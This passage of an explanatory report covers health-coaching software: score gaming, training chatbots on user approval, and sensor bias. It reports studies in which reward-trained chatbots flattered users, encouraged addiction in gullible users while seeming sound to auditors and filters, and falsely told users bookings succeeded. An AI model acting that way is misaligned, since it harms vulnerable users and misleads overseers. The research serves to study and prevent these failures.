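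A stronger test followed 14,663 Fitbit users who had no high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease at the start. Of these, 1,402 later developed at least one of the conditions. Each extra year of health age relative to actual age was associated with a 2% higher rate of disease (95% confidence interval 1% to 4%), after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. Each year of actual age was associated with about the same increase, so the scale is at least reasonable. But the score improved prediction only slightly. A model using age, sex and body mass index correctly identified which of two people would fall ill sooner 64.9% of the time, and adding the score raised this to 65.4%.

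These results describe people whose scores differed for ordinary reasons, so they can't show that someone who lowers the score by following an optimised plan will avoid disease. Among 1,464 people tracked for two years, the score improved by at least a year in 549 and worsened by at least a year in 511, but no coaching plan caused those changes.

Lee and colleagues tested the plans by having a language model write two for each of 49 people. One plan used only the person's wearable history, and the other also used their health age and the forecasts. Five lifestyle coaches compared every pair without knowing which was which. They preferred the forecast-based plan in 71.4% of 245 comparisons and expected people to stick to it better in 71.0%. Five clinicians rated the recommended exercise as safe in 99.2% of ratings for the forecast-based plans and 97.6% for the others, a difference that chance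 could explain.

The coaches agreed less than the average suggests. Two of them chose the forecast-based plan 90% and 98% of the time, while the other three together chose it in about 56% of comparisons. For the active people who slept too little, the coaches preferred it 60% of the time overall, which could be due to chance.

The plans differed most in whether they contrasted changing habits with carrying on as before. Coaches said that 73.5% of the forecast-based plans did this, compared with 5.7% of the others. But the instructions for the forecast-based plans included a request for that contrast and the numbers for it, while the instructions for the other plans included neither. A plan with a confident but wrong forecast could have met this criterion just as well. Clinicians judged 12-week plausibility directly, and the gap was much smaller, with 86.1% for the forecast-based plans and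 81.6% for the others. For people with several risk factors, the forecast-based plans did slightly worse, with 76% compared with 82%.

A Gemini model also compared 2,613 pairs of plans and chose the forecast-based plan in 98.2% of its votes. The same model had written the plans, so its choices add little to the human experts' judgments. No one has yet followed these plans in a trial.

### When users game the numbers

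Users can also raise a score without improving their health by feeding it false data. Fortune (2016) collected ways Fitbit owners had logged steps they never took, including riding a horse, playing the piano and whisking biscuit batter. One owner attached a tracker to the family dog to win a step contest, and the dog logged 3,000 steps. Fitbit replied that cheating defeats the purpose of the product. That is a fair answer when only pride is at stake, but people have another reason to cheat when money is involved.

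Discovery, a South African insurer, gives members of its Vitality programme points and rewards for healthy behaviour. Discovery's *Enjoying rewards you didn’t earn?* describes members who lie in bed waving an arm until they reach 10,000 steps. In 2016 the company told members that people were gaming the programme through unverified exercise, as TechCentral reported, and it changed how members earned points. It also stopped accepting workouts from the exercise app Strava because its system couldn't distinguish recorded workouts from ones users had typed in, according to JustMoney.

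That decision also affected honest Strava users, who were probably the majority. The head of Vitality told htxt.co.za that most members did not cheat. None of these accounts gives a rate of cheating, so they show that rewards can attract false data but not how much to expect. Milliman's *The role of wearables in private medical insurance*, an actuarial report from 2020, lists faked activity among the risks for insurers that use wearables to set terms. It also raises a more basic concern about the lack of evidence that people with high recorded activity are better insurance risks.

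By the published formula, someone who walks 3,000 steps a day and fakes another 6,000 by waving an arm would lower their health age by 3.7 years. Typed-in data can be even easier to fake. An optional part of the score compares measured fitness with the level expected for a person's age, sex and weight, and that level is lower for heavier people. Someone who entered a weight 20 pounds too high would lower their health age by about 0.9 years if the device's fitness reading stayed the same.

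Software can detect some faked activity. Popular Science's *The Race Between Fitness Trackers And Fitness Cheaters* describes an experiment in which 14 people tried to fool a phone-based activity tracker. After the researchers retrained it on examples of cheating, it told real activity from fake 84% of the time, up from 38%, though it still could not detect when the tracker was on a dog. Accuracy would probably be lower in a large programme where users keep inventing new cheats, because the experiment was small and the researchers already knew about the cheats it tested.

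StepBet, an app in which people stake money on reaching step goals, flags suspicious records and may ask the player for more data, according to *Put your money where your feet are*. A human can then review unusual cases before anyone loses money. But StepBet also sets each person's goal from their earlier step counts, so a player could get an easier goal by leaving their phone on a desk for a few days before joining. Every step recorded during the challenge would then be real, so a check for fake walking would not detect the manipulation.

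False data can also harm honest users if the tool learns from all users' pooled data. Suppose an app sends a reminder on the last evening of a reward week, and some users respond by shaking their phones to register false steps. The software records a jump in steps after the reminder and treats late reminders as effective. It then sends more of them to everyone, including people who would have benefited more from sleep.

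### Probing a score before optimising it

A developer can look for most of these problems before any user receives a plan. The first three checks below need only the score's formula and a spreadsheet.

1. **List what each input earns.** Write down where each input starts and stops counting, and how much a realistic change is worth. In Coachable Health Age, this shows at once that 6 hours of sleep scores the same as 8.

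2. **Look for bad trades.** Improve one input, worsen another as far as possible without losing the gain, and ask a clinician whether a patient should accept the result. The swap of sleep for exercise takes a few minutes to find this way.

3. **Look for sudden jumps and missing limits.** One optional input in Coachable Health Age adds 6.9 years if a separate model predicts insulin resistance, and nothing if it does not. A small change in the readings could flip that prediction and outweigh everything else a person does. The optional fitness input has no plateau, so each further step up in measured fitness takes off another 1.3 years, down to a minimum health age of 18.

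4. **Run the optimiser on unusual people.** Include someone who is already very active, someone who hardly sleeps and someone with a recent illness. For each top-ranked plan, break the projected gain down by input. If a plan recommends more steps and all the gain comes from a forecast drop in heart rate, the result depends on the forecasting model, and a plateau for steps will not control it. Repeat the run without the safeguards to see which plans they are holding back.

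5. **Test the forecasts on people who changed.** Find users who really did raise their steps or sleep, forecast their readings from the weeks before the change, and compare the forecasts with what followed. Data from a trial that assigned the change at random are better, because recovery from illness cannot then explain the difference. Also restart the forecast from a different week. If the same plan's benefit changes greatly, the forecast is too unstable to rank plans.

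6. **Try to cheat.** Shake the device, lend it to a fitter friend, enter a false weight and lower the starting level before a challenge. Record how many years or points each trick earns, and compare that with the value of any reward tied to the score.

7. **Choose an outside measure and a stopping rule.** Pick something that matters to health and is not in the formula, such as blood pressure or daytime sleepiness. Decide before the first user starts how much worse it may get while the score improves, and stop optimising the score if it passes that limit.

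## Training conversational coaches on user approval

In Coachable Health Age, a formula makes the main decisions by ranking plans, which the language model then writes up. A free-form chat coach has no such formula, and no sensor can measure whether its reply to "I've stopped taking my tablets" was good. Developers often score replies by how people react to them instead, which can reward sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or benefit.

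### How approval becomes a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes the models behind ChatGPT. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals may measure correctness, safety, or whether users like the answer, and the weight on each affects how the finished model behaves.

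Approval can come from paid raters, who compare two replies and choose the better one, or from users, who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, continue the conversation or come back the next day. The company doesn't have to pay users for this feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' heart-shaped "Love" reactions. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the researchers trained a second model on a million examples to predict how likely a reply was to get one, and used that prediction as the reward. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Rewarding approval therefore partly rewards continued use, which has the same weaknesses as app openings.

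Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety the same in three versions of the model and varied only the weight on hearts. Real users then sent each version at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

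People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so the model learned to end chats. The version that gave hearts the most weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still writing. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which would be a serious loss in a coach that needs to ask how much someone drank last night. The heart predictor also gave appropriate refusals lower scores, because people rarely like being refused. Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset this.

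Training on user approval is difficult to apply to health advice because good advice is often unwelcome. Suppose someone with high blood pressure feels fine and stops taking their tablets. A reply that congratulates them on listening to their body may well get a thumbs-up, while one explaining that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms, and that they should ring whoever prescribed the tablets, may get no rating. The training reward doesn't account for a stroke they might have years later.

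In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between immediate and later ratings in online shopping, where the outcome arrives within minutes. They had 200 people ask a chatbot about products and decide whether to buy. One model had been trained on ratings that language models gave straight after the chat, the other on ratings they gave after a simulated outcome. Participants at first rated the two models almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their needs, the first model's rating fell to 2.65 while the second's stayed at 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first model and 23% with the second. The immediate ratings alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second model.

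Users may not correct the problem themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more, and warned that users' positive feedback can strengthen the behaviour in training.

### A coach that learned to encourage addiction

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of how far training on user feedback can make a model manipulative or deceptive. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that behaved well in nearly all of their test conversations before this training.

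In the therapy setting, a simulated user described a habit such as drinking, smoking, overeating or drug use and said they strongly wanted to continue. The message came with notes about the person from earlier chats. Another language model, playing the user, rated the model's reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model to produce more replies like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom group. They repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings levelled off.

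The model began encouraging harmful behaviour within a few training cycles, and its encouragement grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards who was thinking of selling medicines from the pharmacy to buy more cards. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to manage the stock so that nobody would notice.

The advice setting was subtler because its users were undecided. They asked whether to do things such as try smoking or neglect their medication, and decided after the reply. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often.

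Most people seeking help with drinking probably wouldn't reward a coach for telling them to drink, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rated encouragement highly, and their notes implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The others preferred sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while advising everyone else appropriately.

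Suppose a coach has 1,000 users, 20 of them gameable, and each user gives a thumbs-up to the kind of reply they prefer. The coach gets 980 thumbs-up if it gives everyone sound advice and 20 if it gives everyone encouragement. It gets all 1,000 if it encourages the gameable users and gives the rest sound advice. This behaviour is also hard to spot, since an auditor who reads 100 conversations at random has about a 13% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

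Deleting words like "gullible" from the notes would not solve this. In a version where half the users were gameable and the notes differed only in whether the person liked red or blue, the model used the colour to identify the gameable ones. In another version, the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others.

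### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every cycle. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer could have concluded that the fix had worked.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a detailed list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and another that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the overt harm, but the model still learned to cause such harm from the borderline conversations that passed.

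In the advice setting, the filter often missed the nudging. Filtering can also make matters worse. In a travel-booking setting where the booking tool always failed, the model trained without a filter learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. With a filter, it learned instead to talk them out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests of sycophancy also missed the problem. One measures whether the model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another. A second measures whether it praises a poem more when the user claims to have written it. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and there was no difference when only 2% of users had been gameable. Neither test includes a dependent user who wants permission to relapse. An AI judge detected overt harm when it read conversations like those used in training, but usually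 only the developer has access to such conversations.

Williams and colleagues then asked a model from the therapy setting to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). The training had rewarded only replies and never included written reasoning, yet the reasoning changed too. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, the same model answered that it never was. A reviewer who searched its reasoning for hostile intentions would mostly have found concern for the user. The researchers had to press the model hard to explain its motives, so some of the wording may come from their instructions, and such text may not show how a model actually decides.

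The users were simulated and the model was small by current standards, although the same behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models about three times as large. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because real users who skip their medication will not reliably be glad they did. They set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, and did not estimate how often it would. The 2% result partly addresses the concern about realism, because the incentive can exist even if few users respond this way. Still, the simulated users gave far more consistent ratings than real people would, and the training, unlike Meta's, included no separate reward for helpfulness or safety to counter the incentive. Meta's experiment, with real users and a much larger model, produced cheerfulness and needless goodbyes, which are far less harmful than coaching someone to steal medicines.

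### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

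In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company believes that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and had made the changes together, so the episode does not prove that thumbs-up data alone was responsible. It resembles Meta's results, in which helpfulness was lower when hearts were given more weight.

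OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release, and the results of its other tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small live trial liked it, and the company released it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage, among other things, so OpenAI was partly testing the model on the same user approval it had just trained the model to increase. It later promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when live trials look good.

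OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That should filter out flattery that people soon regret. But users can be satisfied without becoming healthier. A smoker whose coach no longer urges them to quit, for example, may stay satisfied for years.

### Sycophancy in health conversations since then

The largest set of figures on real conversations comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled a million chats from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness was the most common subject, at 27%. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of all guidance chats and 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back.

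Anthropic then built practice conversations based on the ways people push back when discussing relationships. A copy of Claude graded the replies against the company's written principles, so this part of the training did not depend on user approval. Anthropic tested the next model, Opus 4.7, by having it continue real chats in which older versions had been sycophantic. Its rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations was half its predecessor's, and it also improved in other areas. Anthropic cautions that it cannot attribute the improvement to the new training alone, because many things change between models.

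People often phrase health questions in a way that suggests the answer they hope for. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found that about 23% of messages asking chatbots about treatment were leading questions, such as whether a particular drug would work for the person's condition.

For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 five-message conversations in which a patient presses a model to agree with an unsafe belief. The patient first asks, then cites personal experience, friends and online articles, and finally demands agreement. Across 20 models, the share of replies that agreed with the unsafe belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 75.7% after the last. Averaged over all five messages, the share was 21.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini and 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Adding a prompt instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the average across models from 58.0% to 43.9%, so developers cannot rely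 on such an instruction to prevent unsafe agreement.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials of five models. Models adopted a user's false medical claim in 2.53% of trials when the user included it in the question and in 6.99% when the user used it to challenge a correct answer. They adopted false claims more often from users who claimed to be physicians than from those who presented themselves as laypeople. When users challenged an earlier answer, fake evidence made the models less likely to adopt the claim, perhaps because they examined the evidence more closely.

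Both groups tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It gave way in 0.41% of challenged answers in the Ping trials and agreed unsafely in 34.9% of replies in MedPRESS. The Ping trials used one challenge to a factual question, while MedPRESS applied four rounds of pressure about everyday decisions. MedPRESS also counted a reply that supported the patient's belief as unsafe even if it included warnings. GPT-OSS-120B graded the Ping trials, including its own answers, though its grades agreed closely with human ones. A quoted sycophancy rate is therefore of little use to someone buying a coach unless they know how hard the simulated patient pushed.

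Tests on diet and addiction found failures that look more like those in the Williams experiments:

- **Eating disorders.** Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, sent three small open models requests such as a 1,000-calorie meal plan for a friend with bulimia. A specialist clinician, who was also one of the researchers, reviewed 268 replies. The clinician judged up to about 30% unsafe when the request was neutral and 68.2% unsafe in risky contexts. Larger commercial models may do better.
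- **Substance use.** *Initial Risk Probing and Feasibility Testing of Glow* (2026) describes a recovery coach with two AI agents. The one that explores what led to a behaviour mishandled 10 of 18 risky messages, mostly by encouraging the behaviour or treating it as normal. When one user wrote that smoking all day kept them functioning, it replied that this made total sense. The agent that works on solutions mishandled only 2 of 21.
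- **Alcohol use disorder.** Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, ran 369 simulated therapy sessions with six AI agents, including ChatGPT and Gemini. They found agents that validated patients' delusions and failed to calm suicidal crises. They argue that harm in therapy usually builds up over many exchanges, which a test of single replies cannot detect.

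None of these tests shows that training on approval caused the failures. Williams and colleagues note that nobody has settled how much sycophancy comes from such training and how much from the text models first learn from.

A coach can avoid the problem without being cold. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), 73–81% of open models' replies that offered emotional validation to users with delusions were unsafe, compared with under 5% for two commercial models. *FIGS* (2026) warns that tests which count empathy as giving in push developers towards paternalistic models, and it scores support for the user's feelings separately from firmness about facts. According to *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026), automated grading can also make the opposite mistake, because the caring language that hides a harmful direction from the user can mislead an AI judge too.

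### Rewarding well-being instead

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in to this mode and could also choose the assistant's role: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it.

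The case for changing the reward is that a coach's replies can cause harm together even when no single reply does. Suppose someone asks every evening whether it's all right to skip tomorrow's walk. "Of course, rest matters too" is a reasonable answer on any one night, and the user will probably like it. After six weeks of this answer, the person has not walked once, but no rating of a single reply has counted against the coach.

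Anderson and colleagues propose contacting willing users days or weeks later to ask about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. Researchers would first use the answers to evaluate the assistant, and would train it on them only after validating them. For studies, they also recommend established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several aspects of flourishing. Tests would run over many turns to check whether the assistant makes users more reliant on it or entrenches their beliefs, and companies would repeat them after every major update.

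Late answers are difficult to learn from because, like a dental check at the end of the Oralytics trial, one questionnaire can't show which messages helped. Meta's hearts are rare too, but each belongs to a particular reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways round this, at rising cost:

1. Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. Researchers would still have to show that these features predict real outcomes.
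2. Train a second model to predict from a partial conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as a more frequent reward.
3. Collect the later outcomes of whole conversations and train the assistant to prefer the kind that ended well.

Follow-up questions, like other self-reports, may also get no answer from people who have given up. A coach could then raise its average by driving struggling users away sooner. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-up data can be sparse, biased and a risk to privacy, but reply that companies already train on engagement and similar stand-ins, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good argument for collecting the data, but a weaker one for training on it before anyone knows which users did not answer.

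Critics also worry about paternalism, since a company that trains for well-being has to decide what well-being is. A coach might keep pressing weight loss on someone who has decided, after years of dieting, to stop. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose offering users free choice, stated reasons and the right to switch modes, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. But free choice weakens the protection, because a person looking for permission to drink can pick the concierge mode. The users whom Williams and colleagues called gameable may also be the least likely to choose a coach that challenges them. A health tool therefore still needs hard limits for serious dangers in every mode.

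The well-being scales are also proxies. A coach could raise someone's life satisfaction by persuading them that their drinking is under control when it isn't. Someone who stops drinking may feel worse for weeks, so the better coach could score lower at an early follow-up.

Liang and colleagues argue that later feedback works in the shopping experiment because the outcome, such as whether a television has the promised resolution, does not depend on what the chatbot led the person to expect. This suggests that a safer measure for health coaches would need the same independence. Ratings of life satisfaction are less independent, because weeks of talking to the coach may have changed the person's standards as well as their habits. Conversation alone is much less likely to change blood pressure or the result of a blood test for alcohol, so these are better outside checks on a coach trained with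 well-being scores.

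## Checking data, sensors and learning for bias

Even a well-chosen reward can work badly for some users. A step count is a poor reward for someone whose tracker misses half their steps, and a trial provides little evidence about people who never joined it. Bias can enter when developers choose whose data to use, devices measure those people, someone picks a label for the software to predict, the software learns a rule, or a language model gives advice. Early errors carry through to later stages, so it makes sense to check the stages in that order.

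### Who the data cover

Wearable data come from people who own a wearable, and ownership depends heavily on income. *About one-in-five Americans use a smart watch or fitness tracker* (Pew Research Center, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of US adults in which 31% of those in households earning $75,000 or more a year regularly wore such a device, compared with 12% of those in households earning less than $30,000. The pattern by race was different, with 26% of Hispanic, 23% of Black and 20% of white adults regularly wearing one. These figures are old, but they show why developers should look at income and race separately.

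Lee and colleagues used three groups of wearable owners for different parts of Coachable Health Age. One group came from All of Us, a US research programme whose volunteers share their medical records and, if they have a Fitbit, its data.

| | All of Us | Pre-training group | WEAR-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Testing whether the score predicts disease | Training the forecasting model | Setting the score's weights and testing plans |
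| People | 22,748 | 96,957 | 2,780 |
| Female | 70.5% | 49.2% | 59.4% |
| Average age | 50.2 | 40.7 | 48.5 |
| Average body mass index | 29.6 | 26.2 | 29.5 |
| Average daily steps | 7,846 | 5,604 | 7,405 |
| Average resting heart rate | 55.2 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

Only 27.3% of the All of Us group were men, so the evidence that the score predicts disease comes mostly from women. An analyst can correct the balance to represent a population that is half male by counting each man about 1.8 times and each woman about 0.7 times. But this weighting assumes that the men who took part resemble the men who didn't. It also requires the relevant facts about each person, and the published table gives no race or income for any of the groups. Lee and colleagues accept that wearable owners may differ from other people in wealth and in how much they care about their health.

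The All of Us and WEAR-ME groups are similar in age, weight and daily steps, yet their average resting heart rates differ by 13 beats a minute. A real difference that large is unlikely, so the two datasets probably calculate resting heart rate differently. In the health-age formula, a rate of 55 adds nothing and a rate of 68 adds about 0.4 years, so a person's score may depend partly on which dataset they are in.

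Groups can also become less representative when researchers exclude people during the analysis. Lee and colleagues' main test included 14,663 of the 18,423 All of Us participants who started without the diseases in question, because the others had no body mass index in their medical records. People with sparse records may see doctors less often, and they are among the people an app could help most. Developers can check for this problem by comparing the people left after each exclusion with the tool's intended users on age, sex, race, income, disability and language.

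Some groups in a study may be too small to support any conclusion. Of the 151 people in the Sweetch analysis by Lalani and colleagues, 35 were Black, 10 were Asian and only 3 were Hispanic or Latino. About 65% had at least a bachelor's degree. A clinic whose patients are mostly Hispanic, or mostly left school at 18, would learn little from this trial about how the app would work for them.

Developers should also check their assumptions about who will struggle. Older participants opened Sweetch more than younger ones did, although older people are often expected to use health apps less. Use did not differ significantly by sex, race or education, but a study this small could miss sizeable differences. Use did differ by body mass index, with a median of 33.5 in the third of participants who used the app least and 30.8 in the third who used it most. Lalani and colleagues warn that such a programme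 could help people at lower risk of diabetes more than those at higher risk.

### Heart-rate sensors and skin tone

Most watches estimate heart rate by shining green light into the skin and measuring how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs green light and weakens the signal. Researchers disagree about how much this affects the readings. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of ten studies, of which four found lower accuracy on darker skin, four found no difference and two had mixed results.

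Hung and colleagues thought exercise intensity might matter. They compared a Fitbit Charge 5 with a chest strap in 25 young adults on a recumbent bike. The strap senses the heart's electrical signal, which skin tone is unlikely to affect. The table gives the Fitbit's average error in beats per minute.

| Skin tone | At rest | Light exercise | Moderate exercise | Hard exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
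| Light | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Medium | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Dark | 3.0 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 16.5 |

Errors of this size could change a coach's advice. For a 26-year-old with a resting heart rate of 65, the study's formula puts moderate exercise between about 115 and 140 beats a minute. That range is only 25 beats wide, so an error of 15 beats could easily lead a coach to tell someone to push harder when they are already working hard enough.

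However, the study cannot fully separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of sex and weight. All eight people with light skin were women, compared with three of the nine with dark skin, and the dark-skinned group was heavier on average. Errors during hard exercise also varied widely among people with medium and dark skin, which suggests that some very inaccurate readings raised the average error.

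Two other studies found smaller effects. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, measured skin colour with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. In 28 adults, skin colour did not predict the size of the error on an Apple Watch or a Garmin tracker. On an armband sold for monitoring workers, skin colour made a difference of only about one beat a minute.

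In *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four watches on 58 people and found average errors of 2.5 to 3.9 beats a minute. The error was 4.5% of heart rate in those with the darkest skin and under 3% in the others, but the darkest group had only four people. Heavier participants had less reliable readings, though their average error was no larger. Unlike Hung and colleagues, Kostrna and colleagues found that percentage errors fell slightly as heart rate rose.

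The Mulholland study also shows how data cleaning can hide a problem. People with dark skin were 36% of the participants, but they accounted for 50% of the Apple Watch's unexplained missing data and 85% of the armband's. They accounted for 33% of the Garmin's, close to their share of the participants. They also accounted for 56% to 62% of the extreme readings on each device, which the researchers removed before measuring accuracy.

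The extreme readings were only 1% to 3% of the data, so removing them was reasonable for that analysis. But a filter like this can discard more of some people's data and still make a device look equally accurate for everyone. A developer should compare errors, missing readings and discarded readings between groups at the exercise intensities the tool will recommend.

### Steps that trackers miss

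Many trackers undercount steps when people walk slowly. In *Criterion Validity of a Consumer Wearable for Step Counting*, 14 people with lung cancer wore a Fitbit Charge 6. When they walked slower than 0.6 metres a second, it recorded an average of 11.9 steps out of 25.2, or 47%. At 1.0 to 1.2 metres a second, it recorded 14.8 out of 18.1, or 82%. *Wearable technology for mobility measurement in orthopedics and traumatology* reports that an older model, the Fitbit Charge 3, typically recorded no steps at slow speed.

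*Why your smartwatch may be misleading your doctor* reports a study of older adults on a treadmill. At 1.61 kilometres an hour, an Apple Watch missed 16.3% of steps and an Omron device missed 44.8%. At twice that speed, the average error of both was close to zero, but the Apple Watch's counts ranged from 0 to 595 with an average of 231, so errors for individuals could still be very large.

Wearables can overcount or undercount the steps of slow walkers. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring* summarises one review that found overcounting below 1 metre a second and another that found the Fitbit One recorded no steps at 0.3 to 0.5 metres a second. A developer therefore cannot fix the problem by adding the same percentage to every slow walker's total.

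A tool might reward wheelchair users for the energy they use instead of steps, but watches can measure this inaccurately. In *Accuracy of the Apple Watch Series 4 and Fitbit Versa*, the Apple Watch had an average error of 29.2% when estimating wheelchair users' energy use, even in its wheelchair setting. The first Apple Watch had an error of about 30%, so the newer model was barely more accurate.

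Undercounting some people's activity can lead a learning tool to neglect them. Suppose a message persuades everyone to take 1,000 more steps, and the software subtracts 500 from the reward as a penalty for sending it. If the tracker catches 82% of a brisk walker's steps, the net reward is 820 − 500 = 320. If it catches 47% of a slow walker's, the net reward is 470 − 500 = −30. The software stops messaging the slow walker, although the message worked equally well for both.

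The same error can also make activity appear to increase when it hasn't. A patient recovering from a knee operation might take 1,000 steps a day all month but gradually walk faster. The tracker's count could rise from 470 to 820, and the software would wrongly record the rise as an effect of its messages.

Developers can do a simple check of a step tracker by having intended users walk at their normal pace, with any stick or frame they use, while someone counts their steps. If the tracker misses many steps, the developer can reward minutes of movement instead, provided the device measures those accurately.

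### Meals that apps misjudge

Diet apps can be inaccurate even before AI is involved. For *Evaluating the Quality and Comparative Validity of Manual Food Logging* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024), dietitians at the University of Sydney wrote three-day food records for different diets, and the researchers entered them by hand into 16 popular apps. On average, the apps overestimated the energy in a Western diet by 1,040 kilojoules a day (about 250 calories) and underestimated it in an Asian diet by 1,520 (about 360 calories). They also underestimated the energy in a diet based on Australian health guidelines by 944 kilojoules.

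Li and colleagues attribute the undercount to the food databases. Many apps rely on a US database with few Asian foods, so users have to pick something similar, and the app may offer only one portion size. For someone on an Asian diet who already eats the right amount, the log would show a shortfall of 360 calories a day, and a coach that relies on it might tell them to eat more.

The researchers then gave 22 photos of food and drink to seven apps with image recognition. The best app identified 97% of the ingredients and the two worst identified 46%, but recognising the food did not guarantee a good energy estimate. The apps underestimated the energy in beef pho and pearl milk tea by as much as 76%. They also underestimated some Western food. One app's estimate for eggs on toast was 73% too low, and another's was 35% too low because it missed the butter. With so few photos, the test is better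 evidence that the apps struggle with mixed dishes and hidden ingredients than that they are generally biased against Asian food.

Newer results are more encouraging, at least for energy. *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images* (Nakagawa and Yamamoto, 2026) tested Claude models on 691 photos of Japanese meals and 1,463 of American ones. Estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 48% of the variation in energy between the Japanese meals and 47% between the American ones. For protein, the figures were 41% and 61%. Salt estimates were poor for all kinds of food, which is a serious problem for an app meant to lower blood pressure.

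These percentages cannot rule out the kind of bias that Li and colleagues found. They measure how closely the estimates rise and fall with the true values, so a model that estimated every Japanese meal at half its true energy could still score 100%. Nakagawa and Yamamoto acknowledge that they did not test for consistent over- or underestimation.

Image recognition can do well on Asian dishes it has been trained on. In *Automatic Image Recognition Meal Reporting Among Young Adults*, people using photo recognition reported dishes such as stir-fried noodles and braised pork correctly 86% of the time, versus 68% with another reporting method. The trial measured whether the app named dishes correctly, which is easier than estimating what they contain.

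By contrast, *NutriVision* (2026) trained and tested its food-photo model only on plates from a Western setting. It makes no claim about other cuisines and predicts that part of the model will work less well on Chinese ingredients. Stating these limits helps buyers see which test is missing.

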